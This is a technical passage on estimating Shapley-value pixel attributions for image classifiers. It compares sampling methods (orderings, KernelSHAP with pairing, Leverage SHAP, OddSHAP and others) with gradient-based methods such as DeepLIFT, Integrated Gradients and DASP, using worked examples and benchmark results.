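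On the tables, the right-angle method did better than reversed pairs in all six cases once the sample was large enough. The step-by-step methods did well with 8 and 10 columns but worse than reversed pairs with 90 and 107. The paper's only image test used a ResNet-50 on eight photographs, each divided into 256 tiles, with 100 orderings per run. The Sobol orderings had the lowest error on all eight photographs, and the other three methods were not much better than reversed pairs.

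The comparison also measured how evenly a sample covers the set of orderings, which doesn't require a network. This measure sets a limit on the possible error, so lower is better. For 1,000 orderings of 10 players, reversed pairs scored 0.027 and kernel herding 0.013. With 200 players, reversed pairs again scored 0.027, but the best alternatives only reached 0.023. The advantage over reversed pairs may therefore be even smaller with 784 players, though the comparison didn't include tests on single pixels.

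**Sampling through the multilinear extension.** The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that one can also write the Shapley value as an integral,

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq,$$

where *e*<sub>*i*</sub>(*q*) is pixel *i*'s expected contribution when every other pixel is present with probability *q*, independently of the rest. A particular coalition of size *s* then has probability *q*<sup>*s*</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−1−*s*</sup>. The integral of this expression from 0 to 1 is *s*! (*n* − 1 − *s*)!/*n*!, which is exactly the weight in Shapley's formula.

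*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) turns the integral into a sampling method. The method moves *q* from 0 to 1 in equal steps and draws two random coalitions at each step. Scoring every pixel against one coalition takes 785 evaluations, as many as one ordering, because the coalition is evaluated once as drawn and once with each of the 784 pixels switched on or off. A second version stops at *q* = 1/2 and uses each coalition together with its complement.

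They measured accuracy on a credit-card table cut down to 15 columns, for which they could compute exact values. With 2,000 samples, the mean squared error was 43% lower than with plain permutation sampling, and 78% lower in the version with complements. On MNIST, they used a network of dense layers only, with 98.2% accuracy, and had no exact values to compare with. Instead, they tracked how much the estimates for 50 images fluctuated as the sample grew from 2 to 200. The estimates fluctuated less than with plain sampling, but this doesn't establish that they were closer to the exact values.

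Okhrati and Lipani also compared their method only with plain orderings and left out the most important alternative, reversed orderings. Part of the second version's gain may therefore come from the complements. When Mitchell and colleagues tested both versions on tabular data, reversed orderings did better than both in every test.

Sampling without replacement avoids drawing the same item twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) applies it to coalitions in a regression method, not to orderings. In tests with 5 and 16 variables, the estimates varied about as much between runs as those of an existing software package that samples with replacement. Sampling without replacement would not help with orderings of 784 pixels, because a random sample of any practical size will almost certainly contain no repeats.

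On this evidence, reversing each ordering is the safest choice for digits. It takes one extra line of code and no extra evaluations. The more elaborate designs have not shown a consistent advantage with hundreds of players.

### When to stop

The number of orderings need not be fixed in advance, because the sampled contributions themselves reveal how much they vary. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced a stopping rule along with SAGE, a method that scores features over a whole data set. The rule works equally well for the map of one image. After each ordering, the program updates every pixel's mean contribution and standard deviation, and it stops when

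$$\max_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt m}<t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr),$$

that is, when the largest standard error is below a fraction *t* of the range of scores. The authors suggest 0.01 as an example. On a map with scores from −0.01 to 0.04, the range is 0.05 and the largest standard error has to fall below 0.0005. If the most variable pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, this takes 40,000 orderings.

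The program should complete a minimum number of orderings before relying on the estimated standard deviations, because a pixel that happens to change nothing in the first few orderings has an estimate of zero. With reversed pairs, it should treat the average of each pair as one observation, since the two orderings in a pair are not independent.

The rule ensures that the map looks stable, because an error of 1% of the range is hardly visible as a colour. The ranking of the pixels takes much longer to stabilise. Even if the 784 scores were spread evenly over the range, neighbours in the ranking would differ by only about 0.13% of it, an eighth of the permitted error. On a real digit, most scores are close to zero, and the gaps between them are even smaller.

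Two pixels on the map above might have true scores of 0.0012 and 0.0010, each estimated with a standard error of 0.0005. The difference between the scores is about one step on a scale of 256 shades. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimates will rank the pixels in the wrong order in nearly four runs out of ten. Reducing the standard error to the size of an average gap in the evenly spread case would take about 60 times as many orderings.

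Schut and colleagues saw a related effect with a faster gradient-based method, whose maps of a sneaker resembled the sampled Shapley map well before the scores had converged. Their measure of convergence also depends mainly on the strongest pixels, because it squares the scores. For each method, Ancona and colleagues therefore reported both the typical error of a score and the rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels in two maps.

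Some tests use only the ranking of the pixels, such as a deletion curve, which tracks the output as one removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest. Before relying on such a test, one can run the sampling twice with different random orderings and compare the two rankings, especially near the top.

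## Estimating by regression on random subsets of pixels, from 2017

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, evaluates the network on random coalitions and fits a linear function to the outputs. The function's coefficients, one per pixel, are the estimated Shapley values. Because every coalition contains some pixels and lacks the others, the regression uses each evaluation for all 784 scores, whereas in permutation sampling an evaluation contributes to the scores of only two pixels.

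The design comes from LIME, an explanation method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published a year earlier. LIME also hides random parts of an image and fits a linear function to the classifier's outputs, but it weights the altered images by rule of thumb, and its coefficients are generally not Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make them Shapley values. While preparing their paper, they discovered that Charnes and three co-authors had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

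### Shapley values as regression coefficients

Write *g*<sub>*i*</sub> for the coefficient of pixel *i*. The linear function predicts that a coalition raises the output above *v*(∅) by the sum of its members' coefficients. The Shapley values are the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\neq N} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}g_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{s\,(n-s)\binom{n}{s}},$$

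on the condition that all the coefficients add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). The weight *w* would be infinite for the empty and the full coalition. Lundberg and Lee therefore require the function to match the network exactly on both.

To see why these weights work, compare two pixels *i* and *j*. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of credit from *j* to *i* must leave the weighted sum of squares unchanged. The move has no effect on coalitions that contain both pixels or neither. The rest form couples *T* ∪ {*i*} and *T* ∪ {*j*}, where *T* contains neither pixel, and for them the condition becomes

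$$g_i-g_j=\frac{\sum_T w(|T|+1)\,\bigl(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr)}{\sum_T w(|T|+1)}.$$

With the weights above, the right-hand side is an average in which every size of *T* counts equally. Subtracting Shapley's formula for *j* from his formula for *i* gives the same average, so any two coefficients differ by the same amount as their Shapley values. Since the coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same total, each coefficient equals the corresponding Shapley value.

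In the earlier example with three pixels, the output is 1 if *a* and at least one of *b* and *c* are present. The six coalitions between the empty and the full one each have weight 1/6, and the best coefficients are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which are the Shapley values. The linear function fits badly, predicting 2/3 for *a* alone, where the output is 0. Its coefficients still equal the Shapley values because the fit covers all six coalitions and the errors balance. A fit to only a few coalitions can be far off. If the regression used only {*a*} and {*b*}, whose outputs are both 0, it would give *a* and *b* coefficients of 0 and *c* a coefficient of 1.

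### Where the weight falls among 784 pixels

There are C(*n*, *s*) coalitions of size *s*, so together they have a weight of 1/(*s*(*n* − *s*)). Adding this up over all sizes gives

$$\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{s(n-s)}=\frac{2}{n}\Bigl(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{n-1}\Bigr).$$

For 784 pixels, the bracket is 7.24 and the total weight is 0.01847. Coalitions of one pixel have a combined weight of 1/783, and so do coalitions missing one pixel. Together they make up 0.00255, or about 14% of the total. Half of the total weight is on coalitions with at most 20 pixels present or at most 20 missing.

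KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights and then fits the regression to them without further weighting. Of 100,000 draws, about 13,800 contain either a single pixel or all pixels but one. Only 1,568 such coalitions exist, so evaluating each one once would save about 12,000 evaluations at this sample size.

### More unknowns than data

The known total determines one of the 784 coefficients, which leaves 783 unknowns. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that the fit has a unique solution only if the sample contains 783 linearly independent coalitions. Any random sample may lack these by chance, so they conclude that KernelSHAP is not strictly unbiased. Its estimates still converge to the Shapley values, and their random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as in permutation sampling.

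A sample barely larger than the minimum is of little use. With 783 unknowns and 800 outputs, the linear function can match nearly every output in the sample and still have the wrong coefficients, as happened with {*a*} and {*b*}. A black baseline helps because a digit with 150 non-black pixels then has only 149 unknowns.

The SHAP software also offers the lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so a smaller sample is enough. But it introduces a bias, as Ancona and colleagues note, and averaging repeated calculations does not remove that bias. For digits, the bias would affect most of the map, because most scores are small and the penalty sets small scores to zero first.

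Ancona and colleagues ran KernelSHAP without the penalty on LeNet-5 and compared it with their sampled reference maps for 50 MNIST images. With the same number of evaluations, KernelSHAP was less accurate than plain permutation sampling, although both converged to the same maps. They suspected that KernelSHAP's linearity assumption does more harm in more complex models.

KernelSHAP does not need *v* to be linear in order to converge, but linearity does affect its random error. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, derived a formula that covers KernelSHAP and many other estimators. If *h* is the function that an estimator fits, then

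$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(h)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[c_i(S)\,(v(S)-h(S))\bigr],$$

where *S* is a random coalition. The factor *c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*) is the weight of *v*(*S*) in Shapley's formula for pixel *i*, divided by the probability of drawing *S*. To a first approximation, the random error comes entirely from the misfit *v* − *h*.

In KernelSHAP, *h* is linear, so it cannot fit the abrupt change that a class probability may undergo once enough of a digit is visible. The misfit adds noise to all 784 scores. Interactions between pixels also make permutation sampling noisy, but the error in a pixel's score then depends only on how much that pixel's own marginal contribution varies, and most pixels of a digit contribute little. This explanation is consistent with the paper's conjecture, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

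### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed evaluating every sampled coalition together with its complement. They tested this paired sampling on four tabular datasets, using tree ensembles for three and logistic regression for the fourth, which had 100 columns of gene data. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples to reach the same error, with an average of nine times as many.

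Covert and Lee also built an unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which replaces one part of the regression with its exact expected value. Even with pairing, this version needed 40 to 422 times as many samples as paired KernelSHAP. In the formula of Liu and colleagues, the unbiased version corresponds to *h* = 0, so the whole output acts as misfit. Covert and Lee found negligible bias in the original KernelSHAP in their tests and recommend the original for practical use.

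Pairing works because part of the value function has no influence on Shapley values. Any *v* is the sum of an odd and an even part,

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}.$$

If the network returns 0.7 for a coalition and 0.3 for its complement, the odd part is 0.2 and the even part is 0.5. For the complement, the odd part changes sign and the even part stays the same.

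The Shapley values of the even part are all zero. Suppose that pixel *i* joins a coalition *P* in some ordering, and let *Q* be the set of pixels that arrive after it. In the reverse ordering, *i* joins *Q*. The complement of *P* is *Q* ∪ {*i*}, and the complement of *P* ∪ {*i*} is *Q*. For an even function, the contribution in the reverse ordering is therefore

$$v(Q\cup\{i\})-v(Q)=v(P)-v(P\cup\{i\}),$$

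which exactly cancels the contribution in the original ordering. By linearity, the Shapley values of *v* are those of its odd part.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that when pixels interact only in pairs, regression on enough coalitions and their complements gives the exact Shapley values. If an output rises by 1 when *i* and *j* are both present, its odd part is −1/2 with neither pixel, 0 with one and 1/2 with both. Each pixel adds 1/2, so a linear function fits the odd part perfectly. Any 783 linearly independent coalitions and their complements are enough, which takes 1,568 evaluations including the empty and the full image. A single ordering of the pixels and its reverse also give the exact values in 1,568 evaluations.

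Interactions among three or more pixels cause errors. In the three-pixel example, adding the complements of {*a*} and {*b*} changes the estimates from 0, 0 and 1 to 1/2, 0 and 1/2. These are closer to the exact values, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but don't match them because all three pixels interact together.

In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved that paired sampling splits the regression into two independent fits, one to the odd part and one to the even part, for interactions of any order. Only the odd fit affects the scores, so paired sampling removes the noise that the even part would otherwise add.

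Pairing does not always save evaluations. Mayer and Wüthrich showed that *m* pairs are at least as precise in large samples as *m* single coalitions, but the pairs take twice as many evaluations. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, compared pairs with single coalitions at an equal number of evaluations for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP. Pairing reduces its mean squared error whenever the average product of *v*(*S*) and *v*(*N* ∖ *S*) is positive. This product equals the square of the even part minus the square of the odd part, so the condition means that the even part, which pairing removes, has a larger mean square than the odd part, which it keeps. Softmax probabilities are always positive, so they always meet the condition. In ordinary KernelSHAP the misfit takes the place of *v*, and its sign can differ between a coalition and its complement, so the gain is likely but not certain.

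Covert and Lee estimate the error of a map fitted to the full sample by dividing the sample into batches, fitting each separately, and measuring the spread between the results. If a pixel's scores from ten batches of 5,000 coalitions have a standard deviation of 0.002, its score from the fit to all 50,000 has a standard error of about 0.002/√10, or 0.0006. For digits, each batch needs well over the minimum of 783 coalitions.

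### Drawing other coalitions

Musco and Witter (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. It keeps the linear fit of KernelSHAP but samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage, a standard measure of how strongly a regression can depend on one data point. A coalition of size *s* has leverage 1/C(*n*, *s*), so all sizes are equally likely. The table compares the two methods for 784 pixels.

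| Pixels present | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 783 | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 or 782 | 6.9% | 0.3% |
| 3 to 20, or 764 to 781 | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| 21 to 763 | 50.0% | 94.9% |

Leverage SHAP also converges to the Shapley values, and its error for a finite sample has a proven bound. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) extended such bounds to KernelSHAP. The required number of samples has two parts. The first ensures a stable fit and, for Leverage SHAP, is proportional to *n* log *n*. The second depends on the misfit of the linear function and grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Calculating the misfit requires evaluating every coalition, so a user cannot work out from the bound how many samples a given digit needs.

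In the worst case, KernelSHAP's bound is higher by a factor of log *n*, about 7 for 784 pixels. But KernelSHAP can have the lower bound if the misfit is concentrated in very small and very large coalitions. On eight tables with up to 101 columns, sampling by leverage gave smaller errors than sampling by KernelSHAP's weights. The paper also constructs a game with the opposite result, and it leaves open which method suits neural networks better.

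### Fitting more than a linear function

A better fit reduces noise, so several newer estimators replace the linear function with a richer proxy model whose own Shapley values are easy to compute. The proxy model approximates the coalition values of one image and is distinct from a surrogate network, which supplies those values.

PolySHAP (Fumagalli et al., 2026) adds terms for groups of pixels. Each term has a coefficient that counts only when the whole group is present, and the final scores split it equally among the group's pixels. The estimates converge to the true Shapley values, because the best polynomial fit over all coalitions has the same Shapley values as *v*.

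With 784 pixels, the method has too many terms to be practical. There are 306,936 pairs, and including them brings no gain with paired sampling, because the linear fit already accounts for them. The next step would add about 80 million groups of three. Computing time grows with the square of the number of terms, and the regression needs at least as many coalitions as terms.

Witter and co-workers introduced RegressionMSR in 2025. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the sampled outputs, adding each new tree to correct the errors of the previous ones, and then computes the trees' exact Shapley values with the shortcut for decision trees. These values alone would not converge to the right answer, because the trees may never match the network, even with unlimited data. RegressionMSR converges because it also estimates the Shapley values of the misfit by sampling and adds them to the trees' values,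 as in the formula of Liu and colleagues. If the trees reduce a typical misfit from 0.3 to 0.03, the correction needs about a hundredth of the samples for the same error.

OddSHAP, the estimator in the 2026 paper by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits only the odd part of *v*. It builds this part from functions that equal 1 if an even number of pixels from some group *T* are present and −1 otherwise. Swapping the present and absent pixels flips the sign of such a function only if *T* has an odd number of members, so OddSHAP uses only groups of one, three, five and so on. It first fits boosted trees to find the groups that matter, then runs a regression on those groups alone. This avoids the 80 million terms, and the estimates still converge.

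Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on eight tasks with 14 to 101 players. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the tasks. Their outputs have different units, so errors can be compared only within a column.

| Estimator | Vision transformer, 16 players | Cancer table, 30 | NHANES health table, 79 | Crime table, 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,705 | 2,281 | 5,864 | 11,126 |
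| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 0.00011 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.000032 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP, groups of up to 3 | 0.000038 | 0.000040 | – | – |
| Tree proxy, uncorrected | 0.000046 | 0.00042 | 0.00070 | 5.3 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000010 | 0.00030 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.0000042 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight tasks, 1.5, followed by RegressionMSR with 2.6. On the crime table, its error was about a twentieth of permutation sampling's. The results for the trees varied more. On the cancer table, RegressionMSR did worse than permutation sampling, and the uncorrected trees did worse still.

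Leverage SHAP, which fits only a linear function, had a lower error than permutation sampling on all eight tasks, by factors of 3 to 16. This is the reverse of the 2019 result for KernelSHAP on MNIST. The two experiments differ in how they sample coalitions, which models they use and how many players there are, so they do not show which difference explains the opposite results.

### Choosing the next coalition

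All the estimators in the table choose their coalitions without regard to which pixels have proved important so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the earlier outputs to decide which pair of coalitions to evaluate next. Its proxy model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the output of an untested coalition from those of similar ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Two coalitions are similar if they differ in few pixels, and the method learns how much a difference in each pixel matters. It then picks the pair that should reduce the uncertainty of the Shapley values the most.

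An earlier version, ShaplEIG, took hours or even days to run because of the calculation between evaluations. ShapleyOG models only the odd part, which halves the data, and updates its learned settings less often. In the paper's tests, this cut the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634 with no loss of accuracy. The estimates converge to the Shapley values when the settings are fixed and the outputs are exact.

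Choosing coalitions in this way helps only when evaluations are slow. Given the same total time, ShapleyOG did better on average than Leverage SHAP, RegressionMSR and OddSHAP once an evaluation took a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. A small digit network is much faster. The speed that Schut and colleagues measured on Fashion-MNIST comes to about 240 evaluations in a tenth of a second. For such a network, evaluating more random coalitions is probably a better use of the time.

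EASE, Liu and colleagues' estimator, adapts its sampling only once. It fits a proxy model to a first batch of coalitions, uses the proxy's errors to decide which kinds of coalition to draw more often, and then draws a second batch.

Memory is also an obstacle for larger images. KernelSHAP solves a system of equations with *n*<sup>2</sup> entries, which take up about 5 megabytes for 784 pixels but 181 gigabytes for the 150,528 colour values of a ResNet-50 input. Adalina, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, avoids this system, and its memory use grows only in proportion to *n*. To reduce noise, it fits a function whose Shapley values are all zero and subtracts it from the outputs.

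### Tests with 784 players or more

The benchmarks for OddSHAP and ShapleyOG go up to about 100 players. In 2026, Boetius and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but scored square patches instead of single pixels. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues tested single inputs, with 784 players on MNIST and 3,072 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their classifiers were boosted trees, for which they could compute exact Shapley values as a reference.

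They explained the first ten test images of each set and replaced missing values with those of one training image. Estimators that solve a regression were faster and more accurate than those related to the unbiased version, and the gap widened with the number of players. The experiments required a change to the Leverage SHAP program, because the number of medium-sized coalitions is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic.

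After 100,000 samples on MNIST, about as many evaluations as 127 orderings require, all the methods did about equally well on tests that add or remove the 100 highest-scoring pixels. KernelSHAP's estimates had a very high rank correlation with the exact scores. The authors suggest that it benefits from starting with the smallest and largest coalitions, which Leverage SHAP rarely draws. On CIFAR-10, their own estimators improved the rank correlation considerably.

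These results may not carry over to a convolutional network. In the tests on tabular data, the same authors limited each tree to a depth of ten, so no path tests more than ten inputs. Such trees have no interactions among more than ten pixels, whereas the dense layers of a convolutional network combine the whole image. Of the experiments described here, only the one by Ancona and colleagues compares regression with permutation sampling for the individual pixels of such a network. It predates every estimator in the benchmark table except permutation sampling.

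Anyone with a digit network can run the missing comparison on it. Ten thousand orderings give a reference map for one image in about an hour at the speed Schut and colleagues measured. One can then run paired KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and reversed orderings with 78,500 evaluations each, the number that 100 orderings take, and see which method's map is closest to the reference.

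## Estimates that use the network's own layers and gradients, from 2017

Random orderings and regression use only the network's inputs and outputs, and an accurate map of a digit can take millions of evaluations. With access to the network's weights, one can also run a backward pass, which works back through the layers from the output for one class and uses the chain rule to calculate a derivative for each pixel. Each derivative is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and together the derivatives form the gradient. A backward pass takes a few times as long as an evaluation, however many pixels the image has.

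In a linear classifier, the derivative for pixel *i* is its weight β<sub>*i*</sub>. Multiplying this weight by the difference between the pixel's brightness *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and its replacement *r*<sub>*i*</sub> gives the exact Shapley value, β<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>), so a single backward pass gives the whole map. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a black baseline. On nonlinear networks, these methods generally disagree with one another and with the Shapley values.

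The plain gradient fails where the output has levelled off. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. If both inputs are 1, a slight change in either leaves the output at 1, so both derivatives are zero. Deleting one input at a time also gives two zeros, although the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Digit classifiers also level off, and their gradients are weakest for the most confident predictions, because the derivative of a softmax probability *p* with respect to its own score is *p*(1 − *p*), which falls from 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999.

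### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and her co-authors proposed, avoids this problem by comparing the image with a reference image, an all-black one for MNIST. It sends both images through the network and records how much the value of every unit differs between them. It then works backwards, using multipliers in place of derivatives. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a ReLU, under the paper's Rescale rule, the multiplier is the difference in output divided by the difference in input. To score a pixel, DeepLIFT takes the product of the multipliers along each route from the output to that pixel, adds up these products, and multiplies the total by the pixel's own difference. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs.

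The capped sum equals 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>). As *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> both go from 0 to 1, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2. Each of *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> therefore scores 1/2, which is its Shapley value.

In deeper networks, the results can be wrong even if every step is right. In the earlier example with three pixels, the output is 1 if *a* and at least one of *b* and *c* are present. A network can compute this in two steps, first *h* = min(1, *b* + *c*) and then ReLU(*a* + *h* − 1). DeepLIFT divides the output equally between *a* and *h*, and divides the share of *h* equally between *b* and *c*. Each division matches the Shapley values of that step, but the result is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, whereas the Shapley values of the whole are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The last step treats *h* as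 a single player, equally likely to arrive before or after *a*. But *h* reaches 1 as soon as either *b* or *c* arrives, which happens before *a* in two thirds of the orderings.

The chain rule therefore does not hold for Shapley values in general, and the scores can depend on how the network is built. Another network could compute the same example as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a+c-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2).$$

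It has the same output on all eight coalitions, but here DeepLIFT gives exactly 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) object in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that DeepLIFT can give different scores even for two networks that agree on every possible input.

The Rescale rule can also fail within a single step. One example is min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of 0. The output is 0 unless both inputs are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, but the Rescale rule gives 1 to the smaller input and 0 to the larger. To correct this, Shrikumar and her co-authors added the RevealCancel rule. It separates the influences that raise a ReLU's input from those that lower it, treats each group as a player, and gives each its Shapley value. In this example, it gives 1/2 to each input.

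DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same year, extends this idea to every component. It calculates Shapley values for each simple part of the network (a weighted sum, a unit with one input or a max-pooling block), turns them into multipliers and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. For a pooling block with values 5, 4, 0 and 0 and a reference of 0, the gradient assigns the whole output of 5 to the largest value. The Shapley values are 3, 2, 0 and 0, because the two largest values share the first 4 equally and the largest alone gets the remaining 1. DeepSHAP still gives the same wrong answer as DeepLIFT on the two-step network above, because it uses the same chain rule. Ancona and colleagues left it out of their tests because they considered it equivalent to the Rescale rule when the baseline is a fixed black image.

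### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed Integrated Gradients, which needs no special rules for layers. It fades the image in from the baseline, with all pixels brightening together, and averages the gradient along the way. With *F* for the network's output and α for the fraction of the way from baseline *r* to image *x*, pixel *i* scores

$$(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

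The scores add up to the output on the image minus the output on the baseline. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced images approximates the integral, with one gradient calculation per image. In a linear classifier, the derivative is the same along the whole path, so the formula gives β<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>) again.

This integral is the Aumann-Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for games with infinitely many players, each of negligible size. Suppose we cut each pixel's brightness into a thousand slivers, treat each sliver as a player, and add all 784,000 in random order. When we have added half of them, each pixel has about half of its brightness, so the image is a dim copy of the digit. As the slivers get finer, all random orders approach the same steady brightening of the whole image.

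Owen's formula for the Shapley value, described with the sampling methods, is also an integral from 0 to 1. At the halfway point, it averages a pixel's contribution over random coalitions, each with about half of the other pixels at full brightness. Integrated Gradients instead takes the derivative on one image with every pixel at half brightness. The two methods give the same values if the output is a sum of products in which no pixel is multiplied by itself. For a network with ReLU units, they may differ. In the three-pixel example, Integrated Gradients gives the exact Shapley values, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, for both networks. For the smaller of 1 and 3, it gives 1 and 0 instead of 1/2 and 1/2, because the first input stays the smaller one throughout the fade.

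Integrated Gradients has its own versions of efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null player property. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem that only the Shapley value has all four, because the theorem covers rules that use only the outputs on coalitions. Integrated Gradients also uses outputs on dimmed images, which are not coalitions.

Comparing mathematical properties has not settled whether Integrated Gradients or Shapley values with a fixed baseline is the better rule. Sundararajan and his co-authors argued that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and proves that four other sets of properties do single out the method. Schut and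 colleagues list eight properties that the two methods share, and point out that each also has properties the other lacks. For example, when a joint cost is divided, the Shapley rule never lowers a participant's share when that participant demands more, but the Aumann-Shapley rule can. Sundararajan and his co-authors call the choice between crediting two inputs with 1/2 each and crediting them with 1 and 0 "somewhat subjective".

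They also gave two practical reasons for preferring their own method: the computation each ordering requires, and the risk that its partly filled images look unlike any in the network's training data.

### Passing means and variances through the layers

Ancona and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, or DASP. It estimates a pixel's average contribution separately for each coalition size, by describing all coalitions of that size at once with a probability distribution. For a black baseline, it works as follows:

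1. Choose a pixel *i* and a coalition size *k*, and consider a random coalition of *k* of the other 783 pixels.
2. Work out the mean and variance of each weighted sum in the first layer, and treat the sum as normally distributed.
3. Pass the means and variances through the remaining layers to get the expected output without pixel *i*.
4. Add pixel *i*'s own contribution to the first-layer means, pass them through again, and record the difference between the two expected outputs.
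5. Repeat for other sizes, average the differences, and move on to the next pixel.

The first-layer calculation uses a standard result about sampling without replacement. Each pixel adds its brightness times its weight to a unit's sum. If these products have mean μ and variance σ<sup>2</sup> over the 783 pixels, the sum for a random coalition has

$$\text{mean } k\mu,\qquad\text{variance } k\sigma^2\,\frac{783-k}{782}.$$

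Suppose a filter window covers pixels whose products sum to 4 and whose squared products sum to 2, while pixels outside the window contribute zero. With 392 of the 783 pixels present, the sum has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.70.

Later convolutions, dense layers and average pooling are also weighted sums. DASP multiplies the means by the weights and the variances by the squared weights, and sums each separately. For a ReLU, it uses the formulas for a normal distribution whose negative values have been set to zero. If the input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the output has a mean of 0.40. Putting only the mean through the ReLU would give 0, so DASP needs the variance too. For max-pooling, it uses exact formulas for the mean and variance of the maximum of two normal variables. It then treats that maximum as normal, although it is not.

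The computation grows with the number of pixels times the number of coalition sizes. Each combination of pixel and size takes two passes, one with the pixel and one without, and each pass takes about twice as long as an ordinary evaluation because it carries variances as well as means. Using all 784 sizes would therefore take about as long as 2.5 million evaluations, or more than 3,000 orderings. Ancona and colleagues found that far fewer sizes are enough if they are evenly spaced. Ten sizes would take about as long as 31,000 evaluations, or 40 orderings.

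DASP came closer to the paper's sampled reference maps for MNIST than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT under either rule, or deleting one pixel at a time. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP needed significantly more evaluations to reach the same accuracy. This is plausible because small samples are noisy. For the typical pixel in the earlier table of standard errors, 40 orderings would leave an error more than four times the mean share.

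Unlike sampling, however, DASP has no guarantee of converging to the Shapley values. Using more coalition sizes removes only the error from skipping sizes. Other errors remain:

- A filter window at the edge of a stroke may contain only three bright pixels. Its sum then has at most eight possible values, which a normal distribution describes poorly.
- Neighbouring units share pixels and tend to rise and fall together, but the method treats them as independent.
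- The values after a ReLU or a pooling block are not normally distributed.

DASP is therefore useful for a quick estimate, but a user who needs to know the error on a particular digit still has to run a sampling method.

### Adding pixels in blocks

Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, or MMBS, combines random orderings with gradients. Schut and colleagues published it in July 2026. It shuffles the pixels, cuts the ordering into blocks of equal size, and adds one block at a time to the baseline image. With eight blocks, each contains 98 pixels. Within a block, all the pixels brighten together, as in Integrated Gradients, and the method takes one gradient at a random point of the fade. If *S* is the set of pixels already present, *B* the new block, and *x*<sub>*S*</sub> the image with only the pixels in *S* present, then each pixel *i* in the block gets the credit

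$$(x_i-r_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl((1-z)\,x_S+z\,x_{S\cup B}\bigr),$$

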